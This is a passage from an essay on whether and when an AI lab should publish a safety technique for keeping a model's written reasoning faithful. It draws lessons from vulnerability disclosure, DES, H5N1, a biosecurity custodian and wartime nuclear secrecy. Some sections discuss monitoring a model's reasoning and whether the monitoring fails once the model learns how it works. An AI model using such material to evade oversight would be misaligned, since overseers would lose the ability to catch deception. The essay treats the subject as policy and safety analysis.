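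None of this shows that the notices slowed repairs in 2025 or sped them up in 2026. The samples are small, flaws in the same product tend to be repaired together, and the mix of products changed. The tracker also has little data on the trial's main aim. For 46 of the 57 flaws repaired in the 2026 list, the date a user's device was first protected is marked "Unknown". One of the few informative entries is for a Samsung flaw from 2025 that was repaired on 7 October. The repair reached a Galaxy S24 Ultra phone three weeks later. Project Zero doesn't seem to have published an evaluation, but it thought well enough of the notices to keep them in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

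The main objection was that even a bare notice can help an attacker. In the Hacker News thread *Project Zero* (2025), the commenter woodruffw pointed out that a small, stable open-source project may make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could concern security. Anyone who knows that one of them fixes a flaw can probably identify it immediately. In a project with thousands of changes, the same notice would be almost useless to an attacker.

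Each notice reveals only that a flaw exists, but several together can suggest where to look. Of the 44 unrepaired flaws on the tracker in early November 2026 that were still within their deadlines, 30 were in Apple's code for handling images. There is no public evidence that attackers have used the list to decide where to look. A lab that repeatedly announces unexplained successes in monitoring written reasoning could similarly reveal the direction of its research.

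The trial is a weaker precedent for an AI lab than it appears, because people already assume that complex software has flaws. An attacker who was 99% sure that Windows contained an undiscovered flaw learns almost nothing from hearing that somebody has found one. But for the competitor in the earlier example, a believable announcement raised the chance of success from 10% to 40%. An announcement that something exists reveals more when it is more surprising, and labs usually have something to announce because their results are surprising.

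### How a repair gives the flaw away

Repairing a flaw changes a program's code, and anyone with both the old and new versions can compare them. If the new version checks the length of a file where the old one did not, the missing check was probably the flaw. Attackers can do this even when the company publishes only the finished program, not its source code. Project Zero therefore treats a public repair as roughly equivalent to publishing the flaw. Users who have not yet installed the update are exposed to anyone who has made the comparison.

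The extra 30 days in the 90+30 rule was based on the assumption that comparing the code before and after a repair took skill and time. Silvanovich writes that language models have made this comparison so much faster that zero time between a repair and an attack is "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". She concludes that withholding details after a repair no longer protects users and may give them a false sense of secrecy.

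This judgement comes from a team with unusually good experience of such attacks, but it includes no measured times, so it doesn't show that an attack follows every repair within minutes. It does suggest that better tools can let people work out instructions from a published product, even if the publisher says no more than before. An independent lab that updates its monitoring software faces the same problem, since a competitor can compare the versions and ask an AI system what the change was for.

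Anthropic shortened its disclosure deadline three days after Google, for a related reason. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. The 90-day deadline was based on the assumption that two people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently. Anthropic says that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. It also says it is seeing more rediscovery, but gives no rate.

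Google's programme for rewarding people who report flaws has seen a similar change. *Expanding Transparency* records 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. This figure is a count of duplicates, not their share of all reports, so part of the increase may reflect a rise in total reports.

Under the earlier model of lead time, faster rediscovery makes an embargo less likely to hold. Suppose somebody else finds a flaw after 24 months on average. The chance that it is still private after three months is exp(−3/24), or 88%. If rediscovery becomes three times as fast, the chance falls to 69%, and the researcher would have to publish after one month to get back to 88%. For the same reason, an AI lab should reconsider a six-month embargo that it chose when competitors' engineers did all their own searching.

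ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes one critic of the shorter deadlines, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who fears that the volunteers and staff who maintain software will "burn out and give up". AI systems find flaws faster than people repair them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports an outside analysis of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets security researchers use its strongest models. The analyst counted 5,276 confirmed flaws in Anthropic's public register in early November, of which only 217 were listed as fixed, though some repairs may be missing from the register. A deadline can encourage a company to make a repair it has been putting off, but it does little for a maintainer who has hundreds of other reports to read.

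### What should have to stay secret

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out a rule for military ciphers that cryptographers still follow. Under *Kerckhoffs's principle*, a system should stay secure even when an enemy knows everything about it except the key. Users can replace a lost key in moments. But if security depends on a secret design, one captured machine or one engineer who reveals the design can compromise every copy of the system, and replacing them all may take years.

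Under this principle, a lab with a secret safety technique has to ask why it is keeping the technique secret. Keeping it secret because competitors would profit from it is a business decision. But if the technique would stop working once people knew about it, it has a defect, and the lab should know this before it tells anyone that its models are safe.

The lab could test whether the invented training step depends on secrecy by training a small model on a full written description of the step and the monitoring that follows, then repeating the test with 100 planted deceptions. If reviewers still caught about 94, the step would pass, and secrecy would be protecting only the lab's income. If they caught 61, the number they caught without the step, the technique would depend on keeping its description from the model. That would be hard to rely on, because published papers end up in training data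 and employees talk.

Many AI safeguards would have trouble passing such a test. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, a system that researchers built to write fake news so they could study how to detect it. Articles that had got past the detector once were harder to detect, unless the detector was then trained on many of the new articles. An attacker with a copy of the detector can practise against it, which is a reason not to hand it out freely. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term *transferability* for the way knowledge of a defence can become knowledge of how to get past it.

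A lab can keep some secrets without breaking Kerckhoffs's principle, provided that they are easy to replace, like keys. The lab can keep private the exact deceptions it plants in a test and the random choice of which conversations its reviewers will read, because it can replace them the same day if they leak. A secret list of the layers that a monitor reads is less like a key, because changing it might mean retraining the monitor.

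Keeping a design secret may still delay attackers as an extra layer of protection. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who contrasts open-source software with minefields. Programmers who publish their code get corrections from strangers, while an army that published a map of its mines would learn little in return. A safety technique is more like the software in this respect.

### The reason behind the DES tables

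The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the United States adopted in 1977, is the closest precedent for disclosing a safety measure while withholding the thinking behind it. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) is an account by a member of the IBM team that designed the cipher around 1974, after a bank asked the company for a way to protect messages between cash machines and a central computer.

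DES uses a 56-bit key to turn one 64-bit block into another over 16 rounds. In each round, eight tables called *S-boxes* replace groups of six bits with groups of four. The S-boxes are the only part of the cipher that simple algebra cannot undo, so the cipher's strength depends on them. The US government published the tables and every other detail needed to build the cipher, but not the reasons for choosing those particular numbers.

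The reasons concerned an attack now called *differential cryptanalysis*. An attacker takes two messages that differ in a known way, has both encrypted under the same unknown key, and compares the results. The comparison helps because the key affects both messages equally. If *a* and *b* are bits of the two messages and *k* is the key bit combined with each, then

(*a* XOR *k*) XOR (*b* XOR *k*) = *a* XOR *b*

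where XOR gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The key has disappeared, so the attacker can follow the *difference* into an S-box without knowing the key.

The box's output depends on its table. Each input difference has 32 pairs of inputs and 16 possible output differences, so a perfectly even table would produce each output difference for two pairs. Real tables are uneven. In one DES table, a certain input difference leads to the same output difference for eight of the 32 pairs, a probability of 1/4. An attacker who chains likely differences from round to round can predict how the final results will differ. A pair of messages that fits the prediction reveals information about the key.

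IBM's team chose the tables to make such predictions fail. One rule was that no output difference could occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs. Other rules forced any chain of differences to pass through an average of at least 1.6 boxes per round. An attacker has to predict about 12 rounds, or roughly 19 boxes. If the boxes are treated as independent, which Coppersmith calls a simplification, the chance that a whole prediction holds is at most (1/4)¹⁹, or about 1 in 275 billion. The best published attack of this kind was impractical because it needed about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing, all encrypted by a machine that held the secret key.

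Anyone who read these rules could have worked out the attack they were meant to stop. The attack also worked against many other ciphers, so after talks with the National Security Agency, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, the designers kept the rules secret to preserve an American advantage. Because of the secrecy, many people suspected that the tables hid a *trap door*, a weakness that would let the government read messages. Coppersmith wrote his paper partly to answer this suspicion, and said the team had been hiding a strength.

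As a designer of the cipher, he had an obvious interest in that answer, and showing that the tables resist one attack does not prove they have no other weakness. But readers could check his rules against the tables, which had been public for 17 years. Outsiders had already worked out several of the rules by studying the tables, so publishing the finished design had revealed part of the reasoning.

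The attack itself became public in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against FEAL, a cipher proposed by the Japanese company NTT. At a conference in 1989 Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a version of DES shortened to eight rounds, without revealing how it worked. He disclosed the attack's existence and a result, which are the first two levels on the scale. In 1990 Sean Murphy published the method in an attack on a newer version of FEAL, and papers by Shamir and his colleague Eli Biham soon followed. Murphy may not have needed a hint from Shamir's demonstration, since den Boer's work was already public.

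IBM's team knew of differential cryptanalysis about 16 years before anyone else, as far as the open literature shows. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* counts 18 years of secrecy, because the team disclosed its knowledge only about two years after the method was published. During those two years its silence protected nothing, while suspicion about DES continued.

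The secrecy may have done the most harm to users of other ciphers. NTT's designers presumably did not know about an attack that IBM had guarded against a decade earlier. The US government saw this as part of the benefit of secrecy, but for a lab whose stated purpose is safety, leaving other people's systems open to a known failure is a loss.

Publishing the DES tables while withholding the reasons for their design worked because the tables could protect users who didn't know those reasons. The same approach would not keep the invented training step from being copied. A competitor can use the penalty without understanding why it works, so publishing its formula and schedule would give away everything the competitor wants. The approach suits a finished safeguard better. For example, a lab could release a filter for dangerous requests without saying how it discovered which requests to block.

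A lab that releases a safeguard today but keeps its design reasoning secret should expect the suspicion that DES met. A zero-knowledge proof, which Google used for its secret quantum circuits, would have been little use to IBM. Such a proof reveals the claim being proved, and IBM's claim, that the DES tables resist differential cryptanalysis, was itself the secret. A dated cryptographic commitment would have helped later, when the IBM team said it had known of the attack in 1974. Others had already published the attack by then, so readers had only the team's word. A lab can avoid this problem by publishing a commitment to its design notes on the day it releases a safeguard.

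### Why a competitor's copy is different

AI researchers have borrowed heavily from these debates. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the graduates who rebuilt GPT-2, criticised OpenAI's delay of several months, noting that software researchers often wait only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe think such borrowing is risky and use their framework to explain why.

One way to judge disclosure is to compare how much publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain less if they would have found the knowledge anyway or cannot apply it. Defenders gain more if many people will work on a solution, if an effective solution exists, and if it is easy to distribute. Nearly all of these conditions favor publishing software flaws. Flaws are plentiful and fairly easy to find, so attackers may already know about them. Repairs are usually quick to write, remove the flaw completely, and reach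 users through automatic updates. Publishing a flaw after a short delay therefore helps defenders more than attackers.

The harms that AI research makes possible often have no fix comparable to a software patch. For example, even a program that could detect imitated voices might have to listen to everyone's calls, and it would sometimes misidentify a real caller as fake. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security, leaving aside the other benefits of publication.

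Software disclosure rules fit the copying of a safety technique even less well. Once a competitor has learned a training method, the lab that published it cannot undo the harm with an update. The 90-day deadline also gives a software company time to fix a specific flaw, whereas a lab's embargo comes with no such task, so the lab would have to set one for itself.

In their appendix on accidents, Shevlane and Dafoe note that when the danger comes from a defect in the technology, researchers can delay publication until they have fixed it. The invented step has such a defect, because a follower can take the saving in compute and drop the monitoring. If the lab could fix this by redesigning the step so that the saving disappears whenever the reasoning stops being faithful, it would be natural to publish once the redesign was finished. Such a redesign may not exist, so the lab would still need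 a latest publication date.

An AI lab with a safety technique also has no obvious party to warn. A researcher who finds a flaw in Windows reports it to Microsoft, which wants it fixed more than almost anyone. The organisations that most need a lab's safety technique are other AI developers, which are its competitors. Telling only a selected few can also cause problems. Project Zero normally refuses to give early reports to third parties, even those a flaw affects, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks, slower repairs and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

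Some of Project Zero's practices would still suit a lab. It sets its deadlines before it knows which companies they will affect, and it keeps a public list of exceptions, which it has granted only five times in 12 years. The longest gave chip makers and others 216 days to deal with Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of processors. If someone else publishes the details of a flaw, Project Zero's policy is to release its own report immediately. A lab with the same rule would end its embargo on the day a competitor's paper appeared, which IBM's team failed to do in 1990.

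## Withheld details in biology and nuclear physics

Project Zero can publish on a deadline because companies can usually repair software. Biologists and nuclear physicists have sometimes made discoveries whose dangers nobody could fix, such as a change that helps a virus spread or evidence that a bomb might work. Some published the result without the details, and others tried to publish nothing. Most of them feared enemies and criminals, not commercial rivals, so their experience is better evidence of how long a secret lasts than of whether an AI lab should keep one.

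### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed more than half of those known to have caught it. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* recounts how Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta in September 2011 that his team had produced a form of the virus that passed between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had gotten similar results. The US government had funded both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

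The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert panel, to review the papers. That December, the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone with harmful intentions repeat the work. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) collects the official statements. On the six-level scale, the board wanted roughly the first two levels public and the rest restricted. Its members explained that nobody had known whether H5N1 could gain the ability to spread between mammals, and that governments could now prepare for that possibility. A hostile laboratory would learn the same fact, and anyone who had heard about the Malta talk already knew it.

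The board had no legal power over the journals. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that the journals and researchers agreed anyway, but that *Science* wanted a "written, transparent plan" for giving the missing details to every responsible scientist who needed them. The government said it was working on one.

In March 2012 the board met again to consider revised papers and new evidence. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to release the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections. It still wanted him to leave out any additional information that would let someone make a highly dangerous, easily spread virus.

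The majority thought the revised papers did not enable misuse in the near term, that the details might improve surveillance of the virus, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling" and would be of little use for surveillance any time soon. All eighteen experts had read the same paper, and they still disagreed about whether it gave usable instructions. An AI lab that asks two or three advisers the same question about its technique should not treat their agreement as proof.

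One board member, Ken Berns, told Holtcamp that redaction had also failed because there was no good international way to send the details to people who needed them, and "no agency was willing to take it on". The board's report still called for such a mechanism.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012, a little over four months after the board's first recommendation was announced. Fouchier's took longer because the Dutch government insisted he needed an export licence. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* quotes a ministry spokeswoman as saying he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 if he published without one. CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reports that he received the licence on 27 April. *Science* published the paper in June.

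The delay of a few months had larger consequences. In January, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had agreed to stop some of their research for 60 days. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that the pause lasted a year. Fouchier had applied for his licence under protest, and his employer challenged the requirement in court, but a Dutch court upheld it in September 2013. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) reports that an appeal court annulled that ruling in July 2015, because the lower court should not have heard a case about a licence that the government had already granted. The annulment left the legality of the requirement unresolved.

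US officials then moved the decision earlier. Under the policies Epstein reviews, government agencies assess the risks of such research before they fund it. The reason, according to Holtcamp, is that nobody can reliably control a finished manuscript. Fouchier had described his result in public three months before the board asked anyone to withhold anything. An AI lab can avoid this by deciding which results to restrict before it runs the experiment, or at the latest before a researcher submits a conference talk.

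### A toxin sequence that turned out to be less dangerous

In 2013 researchers at California's public health department published two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* about what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin. Their tests suggested that no available antitoxin would work against it. After consulting US government agencies, and with the journal's agreement, they left out the toxin's gene sequence. They intended to release the sequence once a treatment existed.

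The sequence stayed out of public databases for about a year while the authors waited for a treatment. Other laboratories, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, examined the toxin and found that it was a hybrid of known types and was neutralised by an antitoxin that had been available all along.

The researchers withheld the sequence because of a measurement that turned out to be wrong. Their decision was reasonable on the evidence they had, since publishing would have been a much worse mistake if the measurement had been right. But the secrecy kept most outside experts from comparing the sequence with those of known toxins, which was the obvious way to find the error.

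The invented lab could make the same mistake. It wants to withhold its training step mainly because, by its own measurement, the step saves a fifth of the compute. If an outsider confidentially repeated the measurement and found that the saving disappears in larger models, the lab would have almost no capability spillover to worry about and could publish the step as an ordinary safety technique.

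### A custodian for dangerous data

Microsoft researchers found a way to let outsiders check a result without making the data public. In 2023 they discovered that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of known toxins that screening software did not catch. Companies that make DNA to order use this software to detect dangerous requests. When the researchers presented their findings at a workshop, a White House biosecurity official told them, "You probably don't want to distribute this," according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025).

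The researchers followed the practice of computer security and told the companies first. One of them, Bruce Wittmann, recalled in a Microsoft podcast that the main screening systems had a first repair within a week or two. The team then tested the repairs on many more proteins and told the industry's international consortium about the flaw in about July 2024. Deciding what to publish took a year and a half to nearly two years. Nobody made any of the altered proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

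*Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague for others to reproduce. Its reviewers wanted some of the details that the team had held back, and government and outside experts gave the team contradictory advice. The team resolved this by giving those details to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* and the podcast describe how the arrangement works.

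1. The researchers went through their material and asked how someone might do harm with each item, and whether publishing it would add to what that person could already do. They published whatever passed this test.
2. They sorted the rest into three tiers of increasing risk. The lowest holds the altered sequences, the next adds the screening results for each one, and the highest holds the software.
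3. A scientist who wants access applies to IBBIS and gives a name, an affiliation and an intended use.
4. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the application. It starts from the assumption that most applicants should get access and looks for reasons to refuse. Anyone it turns down receives the reasons and can answer them.
5. Successful applicants sign an agreement, which includes a duty not to disclose the material, before they receive anything.
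6. IBBIS can release material to everyone when the risk has fallen. Another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes, and Microsoft has given it an endowment to run the scheme permanently.

*Science* accepted the revised paper on these terms and published it in October 2025. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said it contained much more information than the version the team had posted the previous December. The researchers had asked about each item separately and found that many details were safe to publish. The H5N1 board had wanted an arrangement like this in 2012 but had nobody to run it.

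Microsoft designed and paid for the scheme, so its praise for the result is not independent. Alexanian described the scheme as a pilot when the paper appeared, so it was too early to tell whether an approved scientist would leak something or whether the committee would turn away people it should admit. But NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also sees promise in the approach. Its *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar tiers for software, with rules for checking who users are, and says managed access makes it possible to oversee how people use a tool after they receive it.

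### Whether a small AI lab could use one

The lab would need to pay a custodian only while its secret lasts, which will probably be months or a few years. If the custodian charges $100,000 a year, for example, two years would cost $200,000. Permanent custody would require a $2.5 million endowment paying out 4% a year, which a lab of eight people could not spare. The contract could require the custodian to publish everything at the end of the two years.

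Choosing the readers is harder. The IBBIS committee looks for legitimate scientists with a good reason to see the data, and very few of them want to harm anyone. The invented lab is worried about a lawful competitor, whose safety researchers would easily pass the same test. They have real affiliations and want the information to make their employer's models safer, but they work alongside the people who train those models.

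The lab's custodian would therefore have to ask where an applicant works and what that employer could gain. The agreement would have to forbid using the method as well as disclosing it, at least until the embargo ended. Because readers would still remember what they had seen, the custodian could limit the highest tier to people who do not work for a developer, or let applicants run tests on the custodian's computers without seeing the code.

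An AI lab would also need an outside organization to manage access to the withheld details. IBBIS already worked on DNA screening and knew many of the people involved, but the lab would have to persuade a university institute, an evaluator such as METR, or a software escrow firm to take on the role. The Frontier Model Forum would be a poor choice because the lab's competitors run it.

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, proposed something similar for AI labs, which would store findings in private, time-stamped repositories and open them when there was a good reason. They argue for caution because a lab can publish a secret later but cannot take back a publication. However, publishing later does not give other developers back the months they spent without the technique.

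Custody has an advantage over an evaluator's report because a custodian can later let sceptics examine the evidence, including those who disagree with the first evaluator. By contrast, the outside experts who inspected OpenAI's monitoring system wrote one judgement for everyone else to trust.

### Szilard's campaign

Physicists had no custodian in 1939 and, at first, no government that was paying much attention. That January, German chemists published evidence that a neutron could split a uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that each split might release new neutrons that would split more atoms. If an average split releases *ν* neutrons and a fraction *f* of them cause another split, the reaction grows when

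*ν* × *f* > 1

A large enough *ν* would make a chain reaction possible, and perhaps a bomb. Szilard wanted physicists to keep measurements of *ν* out of the journals, where Germany could read them. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was looking for the extra neutrons, and raised the possibility of withholding the results.

Joliot's team found the neutrons and published in *Nature* in March. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, both at Columbia University, had found them too. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* to establish the date, but asked the editor not to print them yet. Szilard's allies then cabled colleagues abroad to propose that everyone delay publication. Physicists in Britain were willing. Joliot replied that the proposal was reasonable but had come too late, because American newspapers had already heard about related work.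 When Szilard's side pressed him, he said he thought it best to publish.

The Columbia papers came out in mid-April, after about a month's delay. On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons for each atom split. The estimate was too high, but it implied that the reaction could grow even if fewer than a third of the neutrons split another atom. By the end of the month, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg had written to German ministries about the uses of uranium, including explosives.

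Those letters might have come even without Joliot's paper, since German chemists had made the original discovery. His refusal was also more defensible than it looks in hindsight, because he had no assurance that every other laboratory would stay silent, and a team that waited could lose the credit to one that published. One refusal was enough to end the silence, which makes this an early example of the unilateralist's curse.

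A second attempt to withhold uranium research, in 1940, was more successful. Germany was now at war with Britain and France, and a paper from Berkeley on the first element heavier than uranium had alarmed British physicists. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, persuaded journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee, which could hold them back. The journals recorded the date each paper arrived, so its authors kept credit for being first, and printed some of the papers only after the war.

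This was still voluntary, but Breit only needed the editors of a few journals to cooperate, rather than every physicist to make the same decision independently. The arrival dates also removed one of the physicists' best reasons to refuse, and a cryptographic commitment could do the same for an AI lab. But no comparable group of editors controls what AI labs publish, because a lab can post a paper online without asking anyone.

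### The graphite measurement

Szilard's most celebrated success was getting a measurement of graphite withheld. The kind of nuclear reactor that physicists hoped to build needed a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. Graphite was cheap and plentiful, but nobody knew whether it absorbed too many. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia found that very pure graphite was good enough. Szilard asked them to keep the measurement secret. Fermi thought this was absurd, but George Pegram, who ran the physics department, took Szilard's side, and the result stayed unpublished until after the war.

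In January 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured a much higher absorption than Fermi did, probably because Bothe's graphite contained impurities. The German programme turned to heavy water, which was scarce and came from a plant in Norway that saboteurs and bombers later attacked. It never built a working reactor. In the familiar version of the story, Germany would have discovered Bothe's mistake and returned to graphite if Fermi's number had been published. The physicist Hans Bethe, who worked on the American bomb, also considered Bothe's error very important.

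The historian Mark Walker disagrees. He points out that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, recognised the problem of impurities in 1941 and told the army's weapons office. Officials there decided that making graphite pure enough would cost too much when heavy water seemed to be available. If Walker is right, the Germans already had the information that Fermi's paper would have given them and chose heavy water for economic reasons.

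Hanle's report makes the familiar version hard to accept in full. Publication might still have mattered, because news that the Americans were investing in graphite could have changed the army's opinion of the cost. Nobody can know what the officials would have done. But secrecy did Columbia little harm beyond delaying a paper and annoying Fermi, so withholding the number was sensible even if it had only a small chance of affecting the war.

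The equivalent for a lab would be not to reveal that a method works after a competitor has tried it badly and given up. That could protect the lab's lead for a long time, but the lab could not plan on it because it would rarely know that the competitor had failed.

### What Flerov noticed

The physicists' silence became more revealing the longer it lasted. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped to discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and he saw that the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

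Soviet spies had also been sending reports on the British project since the autumn of 1941, and historians disagree about how much Flerov's letter contributed to the decision to restart uranium research later in 1942. But his inference was correct, and he made it without secret information.

A competitor can reason in the same way about an AI lab. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the lab has made a breakthrough in monitoring written reasoning. A lab with a breakthrough would stop publishing on the subject 80% of the time, and a lab without one would stop 20% of the time, because projects end and people leave. If the lab goes quiet, the chance of a breakthrough becomes

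(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%

The silence has tripled the competitor's estimate. A lab that had never published on the subject would reveal nothing by staying quiet, so a general rule like MIRI's has an advantage over a sudden exception. A lab that publishes regularly could keep publishing work that doesn't depend on the secret, though a small team may have nothing else to publish.

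### The Progressive case

In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article on the general principle of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a journalist with no advanced training in physics, had worked out the principle from public sources. He spent months reading encyclopaedias and government publications, visiting weapons plants and interviewing scientists. He wanted to show that secrecy about nuclear weapons kept citizens out of a debate about policy.

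A draft of the article reached the Department of Energy, which called parts of it secret. The government argued that under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen who has never seen a classified document. It also argued that facts that were harmless separately could be dangerous together. In March a federal judge forbade publication. He doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster, so his order protected lead time, as the term is used for AI labs.

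The order held for about six months. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had researched the subject himself. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. The magazine had run up heavy legal costs. By fighting so hard to suppress the article, the government had drawn worldwide attention to it and indicated to readers that Morland was at least partly right.

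The Nth Country Experiment had shown how far physicists could get with open literature. Morland's case shows that the person who combines the pieces need not be an expert, and that some of the pieces may come from people who did not know they were revealing anything. For the invented lab, these could include a job advertisement for someone who can read a model's internal activity, an investor's remark about training costs, and a customer's praise for the written reasoning. None of these explains the technique on its own, but a competitor that put them together could reach the third disclosure level before the lab had announced anything. If the lab sued to stop publication of such a summary, the lawsuit would confirm that the summary was accurate.

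### What only a state could enforce

The table compares the power behind each decision with how long the details stayed private.

| Case | Who decided | What they could enforce | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 papers | An advisory board, the journals and the authors, then a Dutch ministry for one paper | Nothing in the United States, criminal penalties in the Netherlands | Over four months for one paper, about six for the other |
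| Botulinum sequence | The authors and the journal, on government advice | Nothing | About a year |
| Altered proteins | Microsoft's team and *Science*, then the custodian's committee | Contracts | Until the risk falls |
| Neutron measurements, 1939 | The physicists | Nothing | About a month at Columbia |
| Graphite measurement | Columbia's physicists | Nothing at first, wartime secrecy later | Until after the war |
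| Hydrogen bomb article | A federal judge | A court order | About six months |

The Dutch licence and the American court order each delayed a paper by months, but neither prevented publication. The graphite measurement stayed secret longest. A few people in one department first kept it secret voluntarily, and the wartime government took over before anyone else had a reason to publish.

A private lab can't require a licence for a competitor's paper or stop a journalist from combining public facts. If another team discovers the technique independently and wants to announce it, the lab can only ask it to wait. Even a government's request can fail. Holtcamp recounts that in 2005 US health officials asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to print a paper on the security of the milk supply, and the journal printed it.

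The lab can sue an employee or an approved reader who breaks a contract. Ordinary courts enforce such contracts, so the lab could appoint a custodian without any special legal power over science. Breit's committee also worked without legal force at first, but it depended on a war that made almost everyone involved want the same outcome. The lab lacks that shared goal because its competitors want the technique.

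Private funding also puts a lab outside much of the government's oversight. Epstein notes that the 2024 US policy on dangerous pathogens, like the earlier ones, covered only government-funded research, and that extending it to private work would require new regulations or a new law. A privately funded AI lab that wants someone to review its decision to publish, or to hold it to a release date, has to arrange that itself.

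## Deciding what to say: a worked case

The hypothetical lab has eight employees, a training step that works and a draft announcement. No outside body will decide what it should publish, so it needs its own procedure. The one below combines practices from AI, computer security and biology, but it is not an established standard.

1. List every sentence the lab wants to make public, including those in job adverts, talks and presentations to investors.
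2. Give each sentence a disclosure level and a purpose, which may be warning, criticism, adoption, trust, hiring or credit.
3. Ask whether a lower level or a smaller audience would serve that purpose.
4. Compare each sentence with everything the lab has already published, and look for combinations that give the method away.
5. Give the remaining draft to people or AI agents who do not know the method, and see whether they can rebuild it within a fixed time.
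6. Publish what passes, and set a date for the rest.

Someone other than the technique's inventor should lead the review, because the inventor can no longer tell which parts are obvious.

### Eight sentences

| Draft sentence | Level | Purpose | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We have a training method that keeps a model's written reasoning faithful to what the model computes." | 1 | Trust | Publish |
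| "Reviewers caught 94 of 100 planted deceptions, against 61 without the method." | 2 | Adoption | Publish |
| "Six deceptions in 100 still got through, and we have tried the method only on small models." | 2 | Warning | Publish |
| "Training to the same score took a fifth less compute." | 2 | Adoption | Show to an evaluator |
| "The gain comes from comparing the text with the model's internal activity." | 3 | Criticism | Show to an evaluator |
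| "The appendix gives the ingredients, the formula and every setting." | 5 | Adoption | Publish later |
| "We are hiring someone who has trained a network to read another model's internal activity." | 4 | Hiring | Withhold |
| "This hash commits us to a full description of the method." | 1 | Credit | Publish |

The deception figures and the compute saving are both at the second level but get different verdicts. The saving would persuade careless developers to adopt the method, but they cannot do so until the lab releases it. Until then, publishing the figure would only show competitors that the method is worth looking for. An evaluator needs the figure, because the capability spillover depends on whether the saving persists in larger models.

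The lab wants criticism of its research direction, and a few outsiders bound by a confidentiality agreement can provide some. They will find fewer errors than the whole field would, which is a disadvantage of waiting.

Other developers can adopt the technique only if they have the full procedure, so the lab can only choose when to release it. It decides to publish within nine months, or sooner if a competitor publishes the same method first, and uses the time to finish monitoring tools that other developers can use. At the invented rates used earlier, a lab that has announced its technique has about a one-in-three chance of still leading after nine months, so it gives up little by publishing then.

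The job advert can be less specific. "We are hiring an engineer who has trained language models" will attract suitable people, and the lab can mention the specialised skill once a candidate has signed a confidentiality agreement.

### Checking what is already public

Read alongside the announcement, the original job advert would give a competitor the research direction and one of the ingredients.

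Suppose the lab also finds a recording of a 2025 talk in which a founder described training a small network to read a larger one, and a settings file in its public code with an entry called "mismatch penalty". Deleting them would not remove other people's copies, and deleting them in the week of the announcement would attract attention. The lab should therefore assume that competitors have both, and ask what the announcement would add. Google's quantum circuits stayed secret for only two months, partly because the team's earlier papers contained the main idea.

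If the announcement and the older material together reveal the technique's main components, the lab has to keep quiet about the technique or accept a shorter lead. This is hard to judge by reading, since even the eighteen experts on the H5N1 board disagreed about whether a paper gave usable instructions. The lab can instead have someone try to reproduce the technique using only the older material and a draft of the announcement.

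### The rebuilding test

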